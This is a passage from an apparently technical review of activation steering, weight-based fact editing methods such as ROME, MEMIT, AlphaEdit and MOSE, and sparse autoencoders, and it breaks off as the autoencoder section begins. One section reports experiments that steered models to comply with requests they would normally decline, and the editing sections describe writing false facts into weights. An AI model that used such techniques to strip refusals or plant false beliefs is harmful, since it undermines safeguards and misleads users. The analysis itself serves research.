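Here p₀(z) is the token's probability before steering. The score m(z) is its average log-probability after the prompts with the concept, minus its average after the prompts without it. As steering gets stronger, a token becomes more likely until the average score, weighted by the model's current probabilities, rises above the token's own score. It then becomes less likely. The table shows this for an invented vocabulary of three words.

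| Strength α | "wonderful" (m = 2) | "good" (m = 1) | "the" (m = 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 9% | 90% |
| 1 | 6% | 20% | 74% |
| 3 | 60% | 27% | 13% |
| 5 | 94% | 6% | 0.4% |

At strength 5 the model writes "wonderful" almost every time, even where the grammar requires "the". Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that the probabilities of words outside the target concept peak at lower strengths than those of words within it. So there can be a useful range of strengths where the concept is prominent but several words are still likely. The peaks also shift with the context, so no single strength is best for every prompt. Their experiments on eleven language models supported these predictions.

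*Steerable by Design* (2026) shows that the useful range of steering strengths can be narrow. In a fine-tuned version of Pythia-2.8B, doubling the strength of a difference-of-means vector raised the score for the target concept from 0.50 to 0.82 but lowered a combined score for fluency and following instructions from 1.01 to 0.25. At ten times that doubled strength, the combined score was 0.04, yet the concept score was still rising because the judge recognised words related to the concept in incoherent text. The trade-off was much milder in a model pretrained to accept a concept as an extra input. Its concept score rose from 0.37 to 1.31, while its combined score fell only from 1.30 to 1.19.

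*How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026) likewise found that moderate steering strengths gave the best balance for personality traits and features of language in Qwen2.5-7B. *A Coin Flip Per Token* (2026) reduced toxicity in Google's Gemma 2-2B and found that perplexity and repetition rose steadily with the share of token positions steered. Steering fewer positions generally required a larger α.

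A steering strength that looks safe on one set of questions may not be safe on another. Raj fixed each strength using one set and then tested it on new questions. The intended effects carried over well, with a rank correlation of 0.945 between the two sets. A setting passed if it still changed the behaviour and kept benchmark losses within the chosen limit, allowing for statistical error. With a limit of 1 percentage point, 37.5% of settings passed, compared with 72.7% at 3 points and 76.8% at 5. Some failures at 1 point are probably due to noise. If steering changes 5% of the answers to 1,500 questions, half for the better and half for the worse, the lower confidence bound on the change in accuracy is still about 1 point below zero.

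### The 67-behaviour matrix

In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) measured side effects across 67 behaviours, including empathy, humour, use of analogies and caution with numbers. They arranged the results in a matrix, with a row for each behaviour they steered and a column for each behaviour they measured. They did this for three open-weight models: Gemma-3-4B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-7B.

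They made each steering vector from about 50 pairs of prompts, scaled it to length 1 and added it at one layer near the middle of the model. The researchers filled in the matrix in four steps:

1. For each vector, they found the widest range of strengths at which the text stayed coherent. Every sampled answer had to avoid heavy repetition, and its perplexity under the unsteered model could rise by no more than 20%.
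2. They steered at five evenly spaced strengths within this range and generated four answers per strength to each of 96 prompts. The prompts covered six settings, such as coding, emotional support and creative writing, because a behaviour like empathy can change only where it has occasion to appear.
3. A separate language model, Gemma-4-31B, rated every answer on all 67 behaviours, nearly always on a scale from 1 to 4.
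4. For each prompt, they fitted a straight line to the ratings as a function of strength. They averaged the 96 slopes and multiplied the result by the width of the range.

For example, an average slope of 5 rating points per unit of strength, over a range from −0.02 to 0.02, gives an effect of 5 × 0.04 = 0.2 points. The researchers counted an effect as significant if the average slope differed from zero after correcting for the thousands of comparisons. They measured all 67 behaviours for every vector, but kept a vector's row of results only if it reliably changed the behaviour it was meant to steer.

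| | Gemma-3-4B | Gemma-3-12B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviours with a working vector | 52 | 52 | 47 |
| Significant side effects | 1,124 of 3,432 (33%) | 1,676 of 3,432 (49%) | 1,562 of 3,102 (50%) |
| Median size of these, in rating points | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Pairs of behaviours with opposite effects on each other | 39 | 95 | 53 |

On average, steering one behaviour changed 22 to 33 others. The largest effect in Gemma-3-4B came from steering the model to explain its policies more clearly, which raised its rating for initiative by 1.09 points. Nearly all of these effects occurred at strengths that had passed the coherence checks, so a fluency test would have missed them. Steering in random directions changed the ratings by only about 0.007 points, even at 7.5 times the usual strength, but this control covered six cells of the matrix.

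A single pattern, in which many vectors make the model either more elaborate (with more examples, explanations and suggestions) or more terse, accounts for about 64% of the variance in each matrix. Answer length explained at most 19% of the variance in the effects, so longer answers don't fully account for the pattern. About half of the significant effects stayed mostly intact when the researchers removed the pattern from the data.

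Some side effects may be welcome, such as more examples when a user asks for clearer explanations. Others can be expected because the two behaviours are close to opposites by definition, such as giving minimal answers and showing initiative. To check whether such pairs inflated the count of significant effects, Ong and colleagues identified pairs of behaviours that almost never occurred together in unsteered text. These pairs made up 12% to 17% of the significant effects, about the same as their share of all pairs.

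The ratings are a bigger concern. A second language model's ratings closely matched the judge's on a subset of the answers, with a rank correlation of 0.93. But when one of the researchers rated answers for 15 behaviours without seeing the judge's scores, the correlation between the researcher's ratings and the judge's reached their threshold of 0.70 for only four behaviours. Some columns may therefore measure something other than the behaviour named in their label.

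### Asymmetry and prediction

Steering a model toward behaviour A can increase behaviour B even though steering toward B decreases A. In Gemma-3-4B, steering for thoroughness made the model disclose its uncertainty more often, but steering for disclosure made it less thorough. Among the pairs with significant effects in both directions, 18% to 26% had effects with opposite signs. Nearly all of these passed a stricter test that required both signs to be reliable: 39 of 39 in Gemma-3-4B, 89 of the 90 testable pairs in Gemma-3-12B, and 46 of 53 in Qwen2.5-7B.

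The cosine similarity between two steering vectors cannot predict such pairs, because it is the same from A to B as from B to A. It also did poorly overall, explaining at most 19% of the variance in effects on behaviours left out of the fit. The best of several variants explained 23%. Raj also found weak correlations between cosine and side effects, as described earlier.

Ong and colleagues therefore represented the steered behaviour and the measured one differently. For each measured behaviour j, they trained a linear probe r_j to predict the judge's rating from hidden states a few layers after the injection. They also fitted a matrix W that predicts the hidden state at this later layer from the one at the injection layer. Both used between 1,288 and 2,039 answers from the unsteered model. The predicted effect of steering behaviour i on behaviour j is the dot product

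(W v_i) · r_j

Swapping the steered and measured behaviours gives (W v_j) · r_i, which can have a different size or sign. The table shows the average rank correlation between predicted and measured effects for steered behaviours whose side effects were not used to fit the method. It covers only the 37 to 46 measured behaviours that the probes could detect reliably.

| Method | Gemma-3-4B | Gemma-3-12B | Qwen2.5-7B |
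|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine between steering vectors | 0.145 | 0.135 | 0.282 |
| Cosine after whitening | 0.244 | 0.274 | 0.248 |
| Probe without W | 0.288 | 0.338 | 0.248 |
| Probe with W | 0.354 | 0.393 | 0.352 |
| Copying the measured effects of the most similar behaviour | 0.466 | 0.518 | 0.523 |
| Limit set by measurement noise | 0.827 | 0.890 | 0.907 |

Ong and colleagues overstate their results when they call the side effects "largely predictable". Their forecast is more accurate than the cosine but still far below the limit set by noise. Across all 67 behaviours, its correlations fell to between 0.22 and 0.30. In Gemma-3-4B, it then did worse than a baseline that predicted each measured behaviour's average effect regardless of which behaviour was steered.

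The forecast got the sign right for 68% to 78% of the tenth of effects it predicted to be largest, compared with 50% to 58% for always guessing the more common sign. The plain cosine got 66% to 75% right on its own top tenth, and the difference between the two methods was within statistical error. The forecast's top tenth contained only about a fifth of the effects that were actually among the largest.

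Knowing which behaviours are generally sensitive to steering is more useful for finding large effects than the forecast is. When the researchers ranked behaviours by their average measured effect and picked the top five for each vector, 42% to 54% of the picks were among the largest effects, compared with 25% to 34% of the forecast's picks. But unlike the forecast, the ranking requires somebody to have already steered the model many times.

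### Choosing the push that disturbs least

Predicting side effects tells a researcher which ones to check. In *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) try to reduce them by changing the vector added to the activation. Any change δ with v·δ = c raises the readout along v by c, and some of these changes may disturb other features less than moving exactly along v.

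If another feature has direction f, the push δ changes its readout by f·δ. The average squared change over all the features to protect is δᵀE[ffᵀ]δ. Nobody can list all of these features, so Nguyen and colleagues replace E[ffᵀ] with the second-moment matrix of the model's activations on ordinary text, M = E[hhᵀ]. This penalises movement more in directions where activations are usually large. The problem is then to minimise δᵀMδ subject to v·δ = c.

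At the minimum, the gradient of the cost, 2Mδ, must be a multiple of v, so δ must be a multiple of M⁻¹v. Scaling it to satisfy the constraint gives

δ = c M⁻¹v / (vᵀM⁻¹v), with cost c² / (vᵀM⁻¹v)

The plain push δ = cv has a penalty of c²vᵀMv. The two pushes are identical when v is an eigenvector of M, meaning that multiplying v by M changes only its length.

In an example with M = diag(4, 1), v = (1, 1)/√2 and c = 1, activations are typically twice as large in the first coordinate as in the second, so a step along the first is penalised four times as much as a step of the same length along the second.

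| | Plain push | Best push |
|---|---|---|
| Change in first coordinate | 0.71 | 0.28 |
| Change in second coordinate | 0.71 | 1.13 |
| Change along v | 1 | 1 |
| Weighted cost | 4 × 0.5 + 0.5 = 2.5 | 4 × 0.08 + 1.28 = 1.6 |

The best push moves just as far along v but reduces the weighted penalty by 36%, because it shifts most of the movement into the coordinate with the smaller weight.

The paper's method, COAST, has a second constraint that keeps the activation's length fixed. For activations of length 1, the general solution is x = (M + λI)⁻¹(Mh − (μ/2)v), where x is the edited activation and λ and μ enforce the two constraints. Setting λ to 0 drops the length constraint and gives the formula above, so the derivations agree. The example works only without the length constraint, because in two dimensions a fixed length and a fixed value along v leave at most two possible points.

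In their experiments, Nguyen and colleagues approximated the solution. They started from Slerp, an existing method that rotates the activation towards v and is optimal when all directions cost the same, and then took one gradient step to reduce the weighted cost. They steered four models with 3 to 14 billion parameters to comply with requests they would normally decline, and tested the models on six benchmarks of 100 questions each. When both methods steered equally successfully, COAST's accuracy was up to 20% higher than that of ActAdd, which adds the vector to the activation.

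Only the comparison with Slerp isolates the effect of the weighting. The table gives averages over the whole range of steering strengths.

| Model | Steering success, Slerp | Steering success, COAST | Accuracy, Slerp | Accuracy, COAST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 51.67% | 52.13% | 65.95% | 65.70% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 52.68% | 54.76% | 60.10% | 60.43% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 7.64% | 6.93% | 71.41% | 71.39% |
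| Gemma-2-9B | 19.28% | 19.48% | 71.88% | 72.17% |

COAST and Slerp are nearly tied, and the paper's table gives no error bars. COAST's most consistent gain was on the GSM8K math problems, where it scored 0.3 to 2.3 points higher than Slerp in all four models. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that a better-tuned step size would help COAST where Slerp scored higher. Most of COAST's advantage over ActAdd seems to come from features it shares with Slerp. Both keep the activation's length fixed. In these experiments, both also scaled the target at each token to the activation's original alignment with v, so steering could shrink or reverse that alignment but not strengthen it, a limit that ActAdd did not have.

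### Do typical activations show what needs protecting?

The weighting helps only if directions with large typical activations are also the ones worth protecting. In the worked example, the push that is best under the weighting moves the second coordinate 60% further than the plain push does. If both coordinates matter equally, it does more damage than the plain push, with an unweighted total of 1.36 instead of 1.

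This could easily happen with rare knowledge. Suppose one feature appears at strength 1 in half of all tokens and another appears at the same strength in one token per thousand. If the features are perpendicular and everything else is equal, the common feature adds 0.5 to the penalty for moving along its direction, and the rare one adds 0.001. The method will readily disturb the rare feature, even if it carries the model's knowledge of a disease or a minority language. M can also penalise movement along a direction too heavily. It is a second moment, not a covariance, so a coordinate that always equals 5 has a weight of 25 even though it carries no information about the text.

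As evidence for their measure, Nguyen and colleagues report that their weighted measure and accuracy had a correlation stronger than −0.9 on every benchmark for Qwen2.5-14B. But the data points came from different steering strengths, and stronger steering increases almost any measure of distance and also lowers accuracy. The unweighted distance might therefore correlate just as well, but the paper does not compare the two.

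Ong and colleagues' results provide an indirect check, because whitening uses similar activation statistics. Whitening raised the share of side effects that cosine similarity explained from 6% to 21% in Gemma-3-4B and from 1% to 23% in Gemma-3-12B, but lowered it from 19% to about 17% in Qwen2.5-7B. The Gemma gains almost disappeared when the researchers removed one component shared by all the steering vectors. Activation statistics therefore contain some information about side effects, but not reliably across models. They also leave out how later layers process a change. Accounting for that with W improved the forecasts in all three models.

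A researcher who knows what to protect can compute M from relevant text, such as medical documents, an option Nguyen and colleagues allow for. A direct test would compare weighted and unweighted pushes that have the same effect on the target behaviour, measuring how much each damages knowledge that is rare in the text used to compute M. Nguyen and colleagues used general web text and general benchmarks, so their experiments don't show which push damages that knowledge less.

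## Rewriting single facts in the weights of an ordinary transformer

Unlike steering methods, fact editors change a model's stored weights. Most use a method called locate-then-edit, which finds the weights that hold a fact and computes a small change to them. In a common example, an edit makes the model place the Space Needle in Paris instead of Seattle. The model should then give the new location however a user words the question, and still place Seattle's other landmarks in Seattle.

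### The MLP as a store of keys and values

An MLP, also called a feed-forward layer, has two weight matrices. The first, followed by a nonlinear function, turns the vector at the current position into a longer vector k. The second, W, turns k into the output v = Wk, which the layer adds to the residual stream. In 2021, Geva and colleagues proposed that this works as a memory in which k is a key that identifies the input and v is the value stored under it.

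In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) treat the whole matrix W as one memory that holds many key-value pairs, rather than describing the memory neuron by neuron. If the keys are perpendicular, W can return every value exactly. If two keys overlap, a simple change to one key's value also shifts the output for the other. Overlapping directions cause the same problem in activations.

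### Causal tracing

Meng and colleagues looked for the layers that supply a fact with a form of activation patching called causal tracing. It takes three runs on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown":

1. In the clean run, the model answers "Seattle", and the researchers record all its activations.
2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the embeddings of the subject's tokens, so the model loses the answer.
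3. In the restoration run, they keep the noise but put back one clean activation, at one layer and one token. The rise in the probability of "Seattle" measures how much that activation contributes.

Across 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters), the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring the hidden state at layer 15 on the last token of the subject ("Needle") recovered 8.7 points. Restoring MLP outputs at that token recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring attention outputs there recovered only 1.6. Meng and colleagues concluded that middle-layer MLPs retrieve information about a subject at the last token of its name, and that attention later copies the result to the position where the model produces its answer.

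### The rank-one edit

Their editor, Rank-One Model Editing or ROME, writes a new value under the subject's key in one of these MLPs.

1. **The key.** ROME runs the model on "Space Needle" after 50 short random texts and averages the k it finds at "Needle". Call this k\*.
2. **The value.** It searches for an output vector v\* that makes the model continue the location prompt with "Paris". A second term in the search penalises any KL divergence from the original predictions after "Space Needle is a", so that the model still treats the subject as a tower.
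3. **The weights.** It changes W so that k\* returns v\* exactly, with the least total squared change for other keys:

Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ, where Λ = (v\* − Wk\*) / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*)

C is the second-moment matrix of the keys, which Meng and colleagues estimate from Wikipedia text. The added matrix is one column times one row, which is why its rank is one. For any other key k, the output changes by

(v\* − Wk\*) × (k\*ᵀC⁻¹k) / (k\*ᵀC⁻¹k\*)

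ROME's weighting protects facts with common keys partly by changing facts with rare keys more. Suppose the Space Needle's key is k\* = (1, 1), and ordinary keys have a mean square of 4 in the first coordinate and 1 in the second, with no correlation between them. ROME then changes the output for the key (1, 0) by 20% of the change it makes for the Space Needle, and the output for (0, 1) by 80%. Without the weighting, both figures would be 50%. COAST weights steering vectors by typical activations in the same way and has the same weakness.

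The key is also the same whichever fact about the subject the sentence goes on to state. The transformer processes text from left to right, so the vector at "Needle" can't depend on whether the tower's location, height or architect comes next. The new value v\* has to work for all of these facts, and the only explicit protection for those that should stay the same is the penalty on changing the model's predictions after "Space Needle is a".

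### Measuring one edit

Papers on model editing usually report three scores. Efficacy measures whether the edit works on the edited prompt, generalization measures whether it also works on paraphrases of that prompt, and specificity measures whether facts that should not change stay the same. Some papers use "reliability" or "success rate" for efficacy and "locality" for specificity.

ZsRE, the older of the two standard datasets, pairs each edit with a paraphrase and one unrelated fact. On 10,000 ZsRE records, ROME reached 99.8% efficacy in GPT-2 XL and left specificity unchanged at 24.2%. But ordinary fine-tuning of one layer lowered specificity only to 23.2%. Meng and colleagues call the specificity score insensitive because the unrelated facts come from such a large pool that they are rarely close to the edited fact.

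They therefore built CounterFact, a set of 21,919 false statements. An edit succeeds if the new answer becomes more probable than the old one. The specificity prompts are about neighbouring subjects for which the old answer is correct, such as another Seattle landmark, and the score is the share of these prompts on which "Seattle" is still more probable than "Paris". The table gives results in percent for one edit at a time.

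| Model | Method | Efficacy | Generalization | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | None | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 |
| | Fine-tuning | 100.0 | 87.9 | 40.4 |
| | Fine-tuning with a limit on weight changes | 99.1 | 48.7 | 70.3 |
| | ROME | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 |
| GPT-J (6 billion parameters) | None | 16.3 | 18.6 | 83.0 |
| | Fine-tuning | 100.0 | 96.6 | 10.3 |
| | ROME | 99.9 | 99.1 | 78.9 |

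A single ROME edit lowered specificity by 2.7 points in one model and 4.1 in the other, far less than fine-tuning did. The specificity score does not capture all damage, because a neighbour counts as intact even if a third answer becomes more likely than both "Seattle" and "Paris". The automatic fluency score, which falls when text becomes repetitive, was almost identical for ROME and limited fine-tuning (621.9 and 621.4), but human readers found a difference. When 15 volunteers compared texts from models with 50 different edits, they were 1.8 times as likely to find ROME's text more consistent with the new fact, but 1.3 times less likely to find it more fluent.

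CounterFact's specificity prompts also leave out other facts about the edited subject, which share the subject's key. *Latent Knowledge Scalpel* (Liu, Song and colleagues, 2025) measures those facts separately from general abilities such as arithmetic. Its editor replaces the subject's hidden representation while the model runs and does not change the weights.

### Does tracing show where to edit?

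ROME's success seemed to confirm causal tracing. Averaged over many facts, edits to GPT-2 XL generalized best at layer 18, within the range of middle layers that tracing had identified. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested whether tracing also identifies the best layer to edit for each individual fact. They traced 652 facts that GPT-J knew and edited each one at nine different layers. They measured success as the rise in the new answer's probability divided by the largest possible rise, so going from 0.2 to 0.6 scores 0.5.

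Edits did not work better at layers with a strong tracing effect, although they should if a fact is easiest to change where the model stores it. The correlation between tracing effect and edit success was −0.13 at layer 6, the usual choice for GPT-J, and near zero at most other layers. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%. Tracing placed many facts at layers 1–3 or 16–20, yet ROME and a later editor, MEMIT, successfully change such facts by editing layers 4–9.

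These correlations are limited because ROME's success varied little between layers. Its average score was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every tested layer except the last. But Hase and colleagues got the same result with other editing methods, success measures, models and datasets. They also designed a variant of editing that resembles tracing, in which the edit must restore the correct answer despite noise on the subject. In this variant, tracing results were related to editing success, but the choice of layer still predicted success much better.

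Meng and colleagues had already offered part of an answer when they conjectured that any of the middle MLPs could store any fact equally well. Layers add their outputs to a shared stream, so a new value written at one layer can outweigh an old one from another. On this view, a successful edit shows that a layer can supply a fact, but not that it did so before the edit. Tracing could therefore be right about where a fact is stored and still be a poor guide to where to edit it. MOSE, an editor from 2026, later did better by choosing a layer for each fact than by using a fixed layer, but it selects for a strong activation and a small required change, not a large tracing effect.

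### Facts that should change too

An edit should also change whatever follows from the new fact. Researchers call these consequences ripple effects. If an edit moves the Space Needle to Paris, the model's output should also place it in France, have visitors pay in euros, and omit it from a list of Seattle's landmarks.

ROME has no mechanism to ensure any of this. Meng and colleagues note that its edits work in one direction, so "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle" needs a separate edit. In the key-value view, this is because a question about Seattle's landmarks doesn't mention the tower, so it never produces the key that leads to the new value. A question about paying at the Space Needle does produce the key. But the search for v\* rewarded only "Paris" after a location prompt, so whether the model answers "euros" depends on how later layers use v\*.

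The edited model may also make up consequences of the new fact. After an edit that changed Pierre Curie's field from physics to medicine, GPT-2 XL wrote that he was known for inventing the first vaccine. This text scores well on a test of consistency with the new fact, although nothing in the edit implies that he invented a vaccine.

The standard scores don't measure any of these inferences. Datasets such as MQuAKE test them with questions that combine several facts, but the 2026 experiments on long sequences of edits mostly leave out such datasets. MOSE's evaluation, for example, consists of the three usual scores and four general tasks, and another 2026 study excluded MQuAKE because it was too small. A high score after thousands of edits is therefore little evidence of how well a method handles ripple effects.

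### Editing many facts

MEMIT, which Meng and other colleagues published in 2023, extends ROME to large batches. According to *Editing Common Sense in Transformers* (2023), it can edit up to 10,000 facts. It works on a range of layers, such as layers 4 to 8 in Llama 3 8B. It first finds the hidden state that would produce the new answer at the last of these layers. Then it edits the layers in order, and each supplies an equal share of whatever gap remains: a fifth at the first layer, a quarter of the remainder at the second, and so on. In each layer the change is

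Δ = RK₁ᵀ(K₀K₀ᵀ + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹

K₁ contains the keys of the new facts, and R contains the gaps between the target values and the current outputs. K₀ contains the keys to preserve, usually from 100,000 facts in Wikipedia. Unlike ROME, MEMIT can leave a gap partly open to protect other facts. With a single new key k\*, it closes a share s/(1 + s) of the gap, where s = k\*ᵀ(K₀K₀ᵀ)⁻¹k\*. The value of s is large when the preserved facts rarely use the key's directions. MEMIT closes 90% of the gap when s is 9 and half of it when s is 1.

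Fang, Jiang and colleagues replaced this compromise with a constraint. Their method, AlphaEdit (Fang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024), allows changes only in directions that the preserved keys do not use. It computes the eigenvectors of K₀K₀ᵀ, keeps those with eigenvalues below 0.01, and builds a projection P onto them. If the eigenvalues were exactly zero, ΔPK₀ would be zero for any Δ, and the layer would give the same output as before for every preserved key. The final change, which replaces Δ in MEMIT, is

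RK₁ᵀP(KₚKₚᵀP + K₁K₁ᵀP + I)⁻¹

where Kₚ contains the keys of earlier edits and the identity matrix I keeps the change small. The guarantee covers only keys like those in the sample. Suppose that in the earlier example the preserved facts never use the second coordinate. AlphaEdit then leaves the output for (1, 0) alone, but changes the output for (0, 1) by as much as it changes the output for the Space Needle.

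Fang and colleagues compared the methods on Llama 3 8B after editing 2,000 facts in sequence, with each edit applied to the weights left by the previous ones. Scores are in percent.

| Method | CounterFact efficacy | CounterFact generalization | CounterFact specificity | ZsRE efficacy | ZsRE specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.85 | 10.58 | 89.48 | 36.99 | 31.89 |
| ROME | 64.40 | 61.42 | 49.44 | 2.01 | 0.69 |
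| MEMIT | 65.65 | 64.65 | 51.56 | 34.62 | 18.49 |
| AlphaEdit | 98.90 | 94.22 | 67.88 | 94.47 | 32.55 |

A broken model that ranked the old and new answers at random would score 50% in all three CounterFact columns, so ROME's scores there don't show that it partly succeeded. ZsRE requires the model to produce the answer itself, and ROME's scores on it are close to zero. AlphaEdit avoided this collapse but still lost 21.6 points of specificity on CounterFact, a loss that ZsRE's score is too insensitive to show. Collapse also depends on the model, since MEMIT still had an efficacy of 98.55% on CounterFact in GPT-J after the same number of edits.

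### Why sequences of edits cause collapse

Each edit slightly changes the outputs for other keys, and these changes accumulate over a long sequence of edits. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit*, proved upper bounds on how large the weights can become after t edits. The bound grows in proportion to t for methods that ignore earlier edits, and with 1 + log t for methods that protect the keys of earlier edits, as AlphaEdit does. From 100 to 10,000 edits, t increases a hundredfold, while 1 + log t rises only from 5.6 to 10.2. The bounds describe the worst case and assume that keys and gaps stay within fixed limits, an assumption that can fail once a model starts to collapse.

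Editing all the facts in one batch avoids this growth, so Liu and colleagues derived a sequential update that gives the same weights as a batch:

W_{j+1} = W_j + λ(v − W_jk)kᵀA⁻¹

In this simplified form of their equation, k and v are the new fact's key and target value, λ is the weight given to new facts, and A is a running sum of the products kkᵀ for all preserved and edited keys, including the new one. Each step corrects only the error that remains in the current weights' output for k. The match is exact if the keys and targets stay fixed, which requires computing them with a saved copy of the original weights. It can fail when an edit in one layer changes the keys in the next, as in MEMIT's usual procedure.

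They tested the MEMIT version on Qwen3-8B, adding one fact at a time. The table gives percentages, and the MMLU scores are for the model with CounterFact edits.

| Edits | CounterFact efficacy | CounterFact generalization | CounterFact specificity | ZsRE efficacy | ZsRE generalization | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 98.8 | 54.4 | 11.3 | 94.8 | 89.1 | 72.5 |
| 5,000 | 95.7 | 51.6 | 9.9 | 93.4 | 86.7 | 72.5 |
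| 10,000 | 91.3 | 49.0 | 8.8 | 90.9 | 84.5 | 70.5 |

General knowledge held up well, with a loss of 2 points on MMLU between 1,000 and 10,000 edits. The CounterFact results are weaker than the "high performance across all three metrics" the paper describes. About half of the edits did not carry over to paraphrases. The specificity scores are hard to interpret. The paper defines specificity as how often the model keeps its original output on unrelated prompts. By that definition, nearly nine in ten of these outputs changed within the first 1,000 edits. But the scores may instead measure accuracy against the correct answer, and the table has no score for the unedited model for comparison.

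Other methods trim each update after computing it, for example by setting its smallest entries to zero. In Liu and colleagues' tests, four such methods delayed collapse by only a few hundred edits.

### MOSE

Xu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Multiplicative Orthogonal Sequential Editing for Language Models*, keep the weights from growing in a different way. Their method, MOSE, multiplies W by an orthogonal matrix instead of adding a change to it. An orthogonal matrix R rotates or reflects vectors without changing their lengths or the angles between them. MOSE chooses the R that minimises

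λ‖RWK₀ − WK₀‖² + ‖RWK₁ − V₁‖²

where V₁ contains the target values for the new facts. The first term keeps the outputs for preserved keys in place, and the second moves the outputs for edited keys to their targets. This is a known problem with an exact solution, which MOSE obtains from one singular value decomposition. The size of RW always equals that of W, and so does its condition number, the ratio of the largest to the smallest nonzero singular value.

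Xu and colleagues reported the following percentages after 4,000 sequential edits to Llama 3 8B. ConceptEdit's edits change the definitions of concepts instead of single facts.

| Method | CounterFact efficacy | CounterFact generalization | CounterFact specificity | ConceptEdit efficacy | ConceptEdit generalization | ConceptEdit specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME, MEMIT | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
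| AlphaEdit | 90.18 | 82.60 | 78.31 | 70.12 | 60.07 | 52.12 |
| MOSE | 98.87 | 98.63 | 89.72 | 78.59 | 72.75 | 68.56 |

MOSE also kept 95.73% of the models' general abilities, which Xu and colleagues measured with inference, summarization, question answering and sentiment analysis tasks. MOSE therefore reduces collapse and the loss of neighbouring facts, but about 10% of specificity prompts still fail on CounterFact and about 31% on ConceptEdit.

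The stable weights alone don't explain this. Xu and colleagues illustrate the stability with random orthogonal matrices, which also keep the size and condition number of W constant but would scramble the layer's outputs. The protection for other facts must come from the first term of the objective, which depends on a sample of preserved keys, as in MEMIT and AlphaEdit. The constraint also prevents MOSE from exactly reaching a target value that is longer or shorter than the current output, because R can't change a vector's length.

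The two 2026 papers report conflicting results for AlphaEdit. Xu and colleagues found an efficacy of 90% after 4,000 edits, while Liu and colleagues reported that it failed after 2,000 edits on the instruction-tuned version of the same model. Differences in the models or scoring may explain this. MOSE and the batch-equivalent method haven't been tested under the same conditions, so their scores don't show which one does less damage.

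### Tests closer to real use

Many efficacy scores rely on teacher forcing, in which the test supplies the correct beginning of the answer. Suppose an edit is meant to place the Space Needle in New York City, but the model answers "Los Angeles". The test marks the first word wrong, then supplies "New" and checks whether the model continues with "York", which it probably will. The model therefore gets partial credit for a wrong answer. Yang and colleagues showed in 2025 that teacher forcing raises scores substantially.

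*The Model Agreed, But Didn't Learn* (Gu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) measured the difference on 1,000 ZsRE facts in Llama 3 8B Instruct, comparing AlphaEdit with two other recent editors, RLEdit and UltraEdit. In the free answers, the model had to write the whole answer itself and match the reference exactly.

| Editor | Efficacy, teacher forcing | Efficacy, free answer | Specificity, teacher forcing | Specificity, free answer |
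|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.74% | 18.10% | 38.21% | 16.20% |
| AlphaEdit | 96.16% | 78.00% | 33.03% | 12.40% |
| RLEdit | 93.60% | 72.50% | 49.19% | 14.20% |
| UltraEdit | 89.88% | 58.50% | 46.54% | 16.70% |

Exact matching rejects correct answers that are worded differently, so the free-answer scores may be slightly too low. A language model that judged the answers by meaning gave AlphaEdit 84.4% and UltraEdit 56.6%. In the specificity columns, RLEdit seems to improve unrelated answers by 11 points with teacher forcing, but it loses 2 points with free answers. The 11-point gain cannot be a sign that RLEdit preserved the unrelated answers. The edited model may simply have learned the style of the dataset's answers.

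Accuracy also understates how much AlphaEdit disturbed unrelated knowledge. The log-probability of the model's original answers to unrelated questions changed by an average of 6.32 in absolute value. If these are natural logarithms, a typical answer became several hundred times more or less likely, although accuracy fell by only about 2 to 5 points. The edited model's scores on MMLU and other benchmarks also fell steadily as edits accumulated.

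Gu and colleagues then asked the model a multiple-choice question with its old answer and the new one as options. The unedited model chose the new answer 33.7% of the time. AlphaEdit raised this to 79.4%, but UltraEdit raised it only to 37.3%, even though the model edited with UltraEdit wrote the new answer correctly in more than half of the free-answer tests. Gu and colleagues take this as evidence that the edit did not replace the underlying belief. A narrower reading is that the edit works only for some forms of the question, so it would still fail for a user who asks in another form.

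Facts can change more than once, so researchers edited the same 1,000 facts three times, first to the correct answers, then to false ones, then back to the correct ones. With AlphaEdit, the model chose the latest answer 79.4% of the time after the first round, 56.6% after the second and 56.8% after the third, even though the third round repeated the first round's edits.

Even short sequences of edits can cause trouble on harder tests. *Beyond the Covariance Trap* (2026) tests whether edited models use new facts when following instructions. The best editor's overall score on Llama 3.1 8B fell from 67.3% after 20 edits to 59.2% after 40.

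Some researchers avoid these problems by leaving the main weights unchanged. *Towards Scalable Lifelong Knowledge Editing with Selective Knowledge Suppression* (Jung, Lee and Lim, 2026) proposes LightEdit, which retrieves relevant new facts, adds them to the question and lowers the probability of the model's old answer as the model generates its response. EngramEdit instead writes new facts into a separate memory table.

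## Splitting a trained network into sparse features and editing those

The methods described so far edit directions or weights that many kinds of information share, then try to limit the damage to the rest. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small extra network meant to separate this information before any edit. It rewrites an activation as a long list of features, ideally one concept per feature, so that a researcher can change one and leave the others alone. Researchers fit an SAE to an already trained model, whereas a Backpack language model learns separate word senses during its own training.

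### How a sparse autoencoder works

The SAE's encoder turns an activation h into a list of feature strengths f, and its decoder turns the list back into an approximation of h:

f = σ(W_enc h + b_enc)

h′ = W_dec f + b_dec

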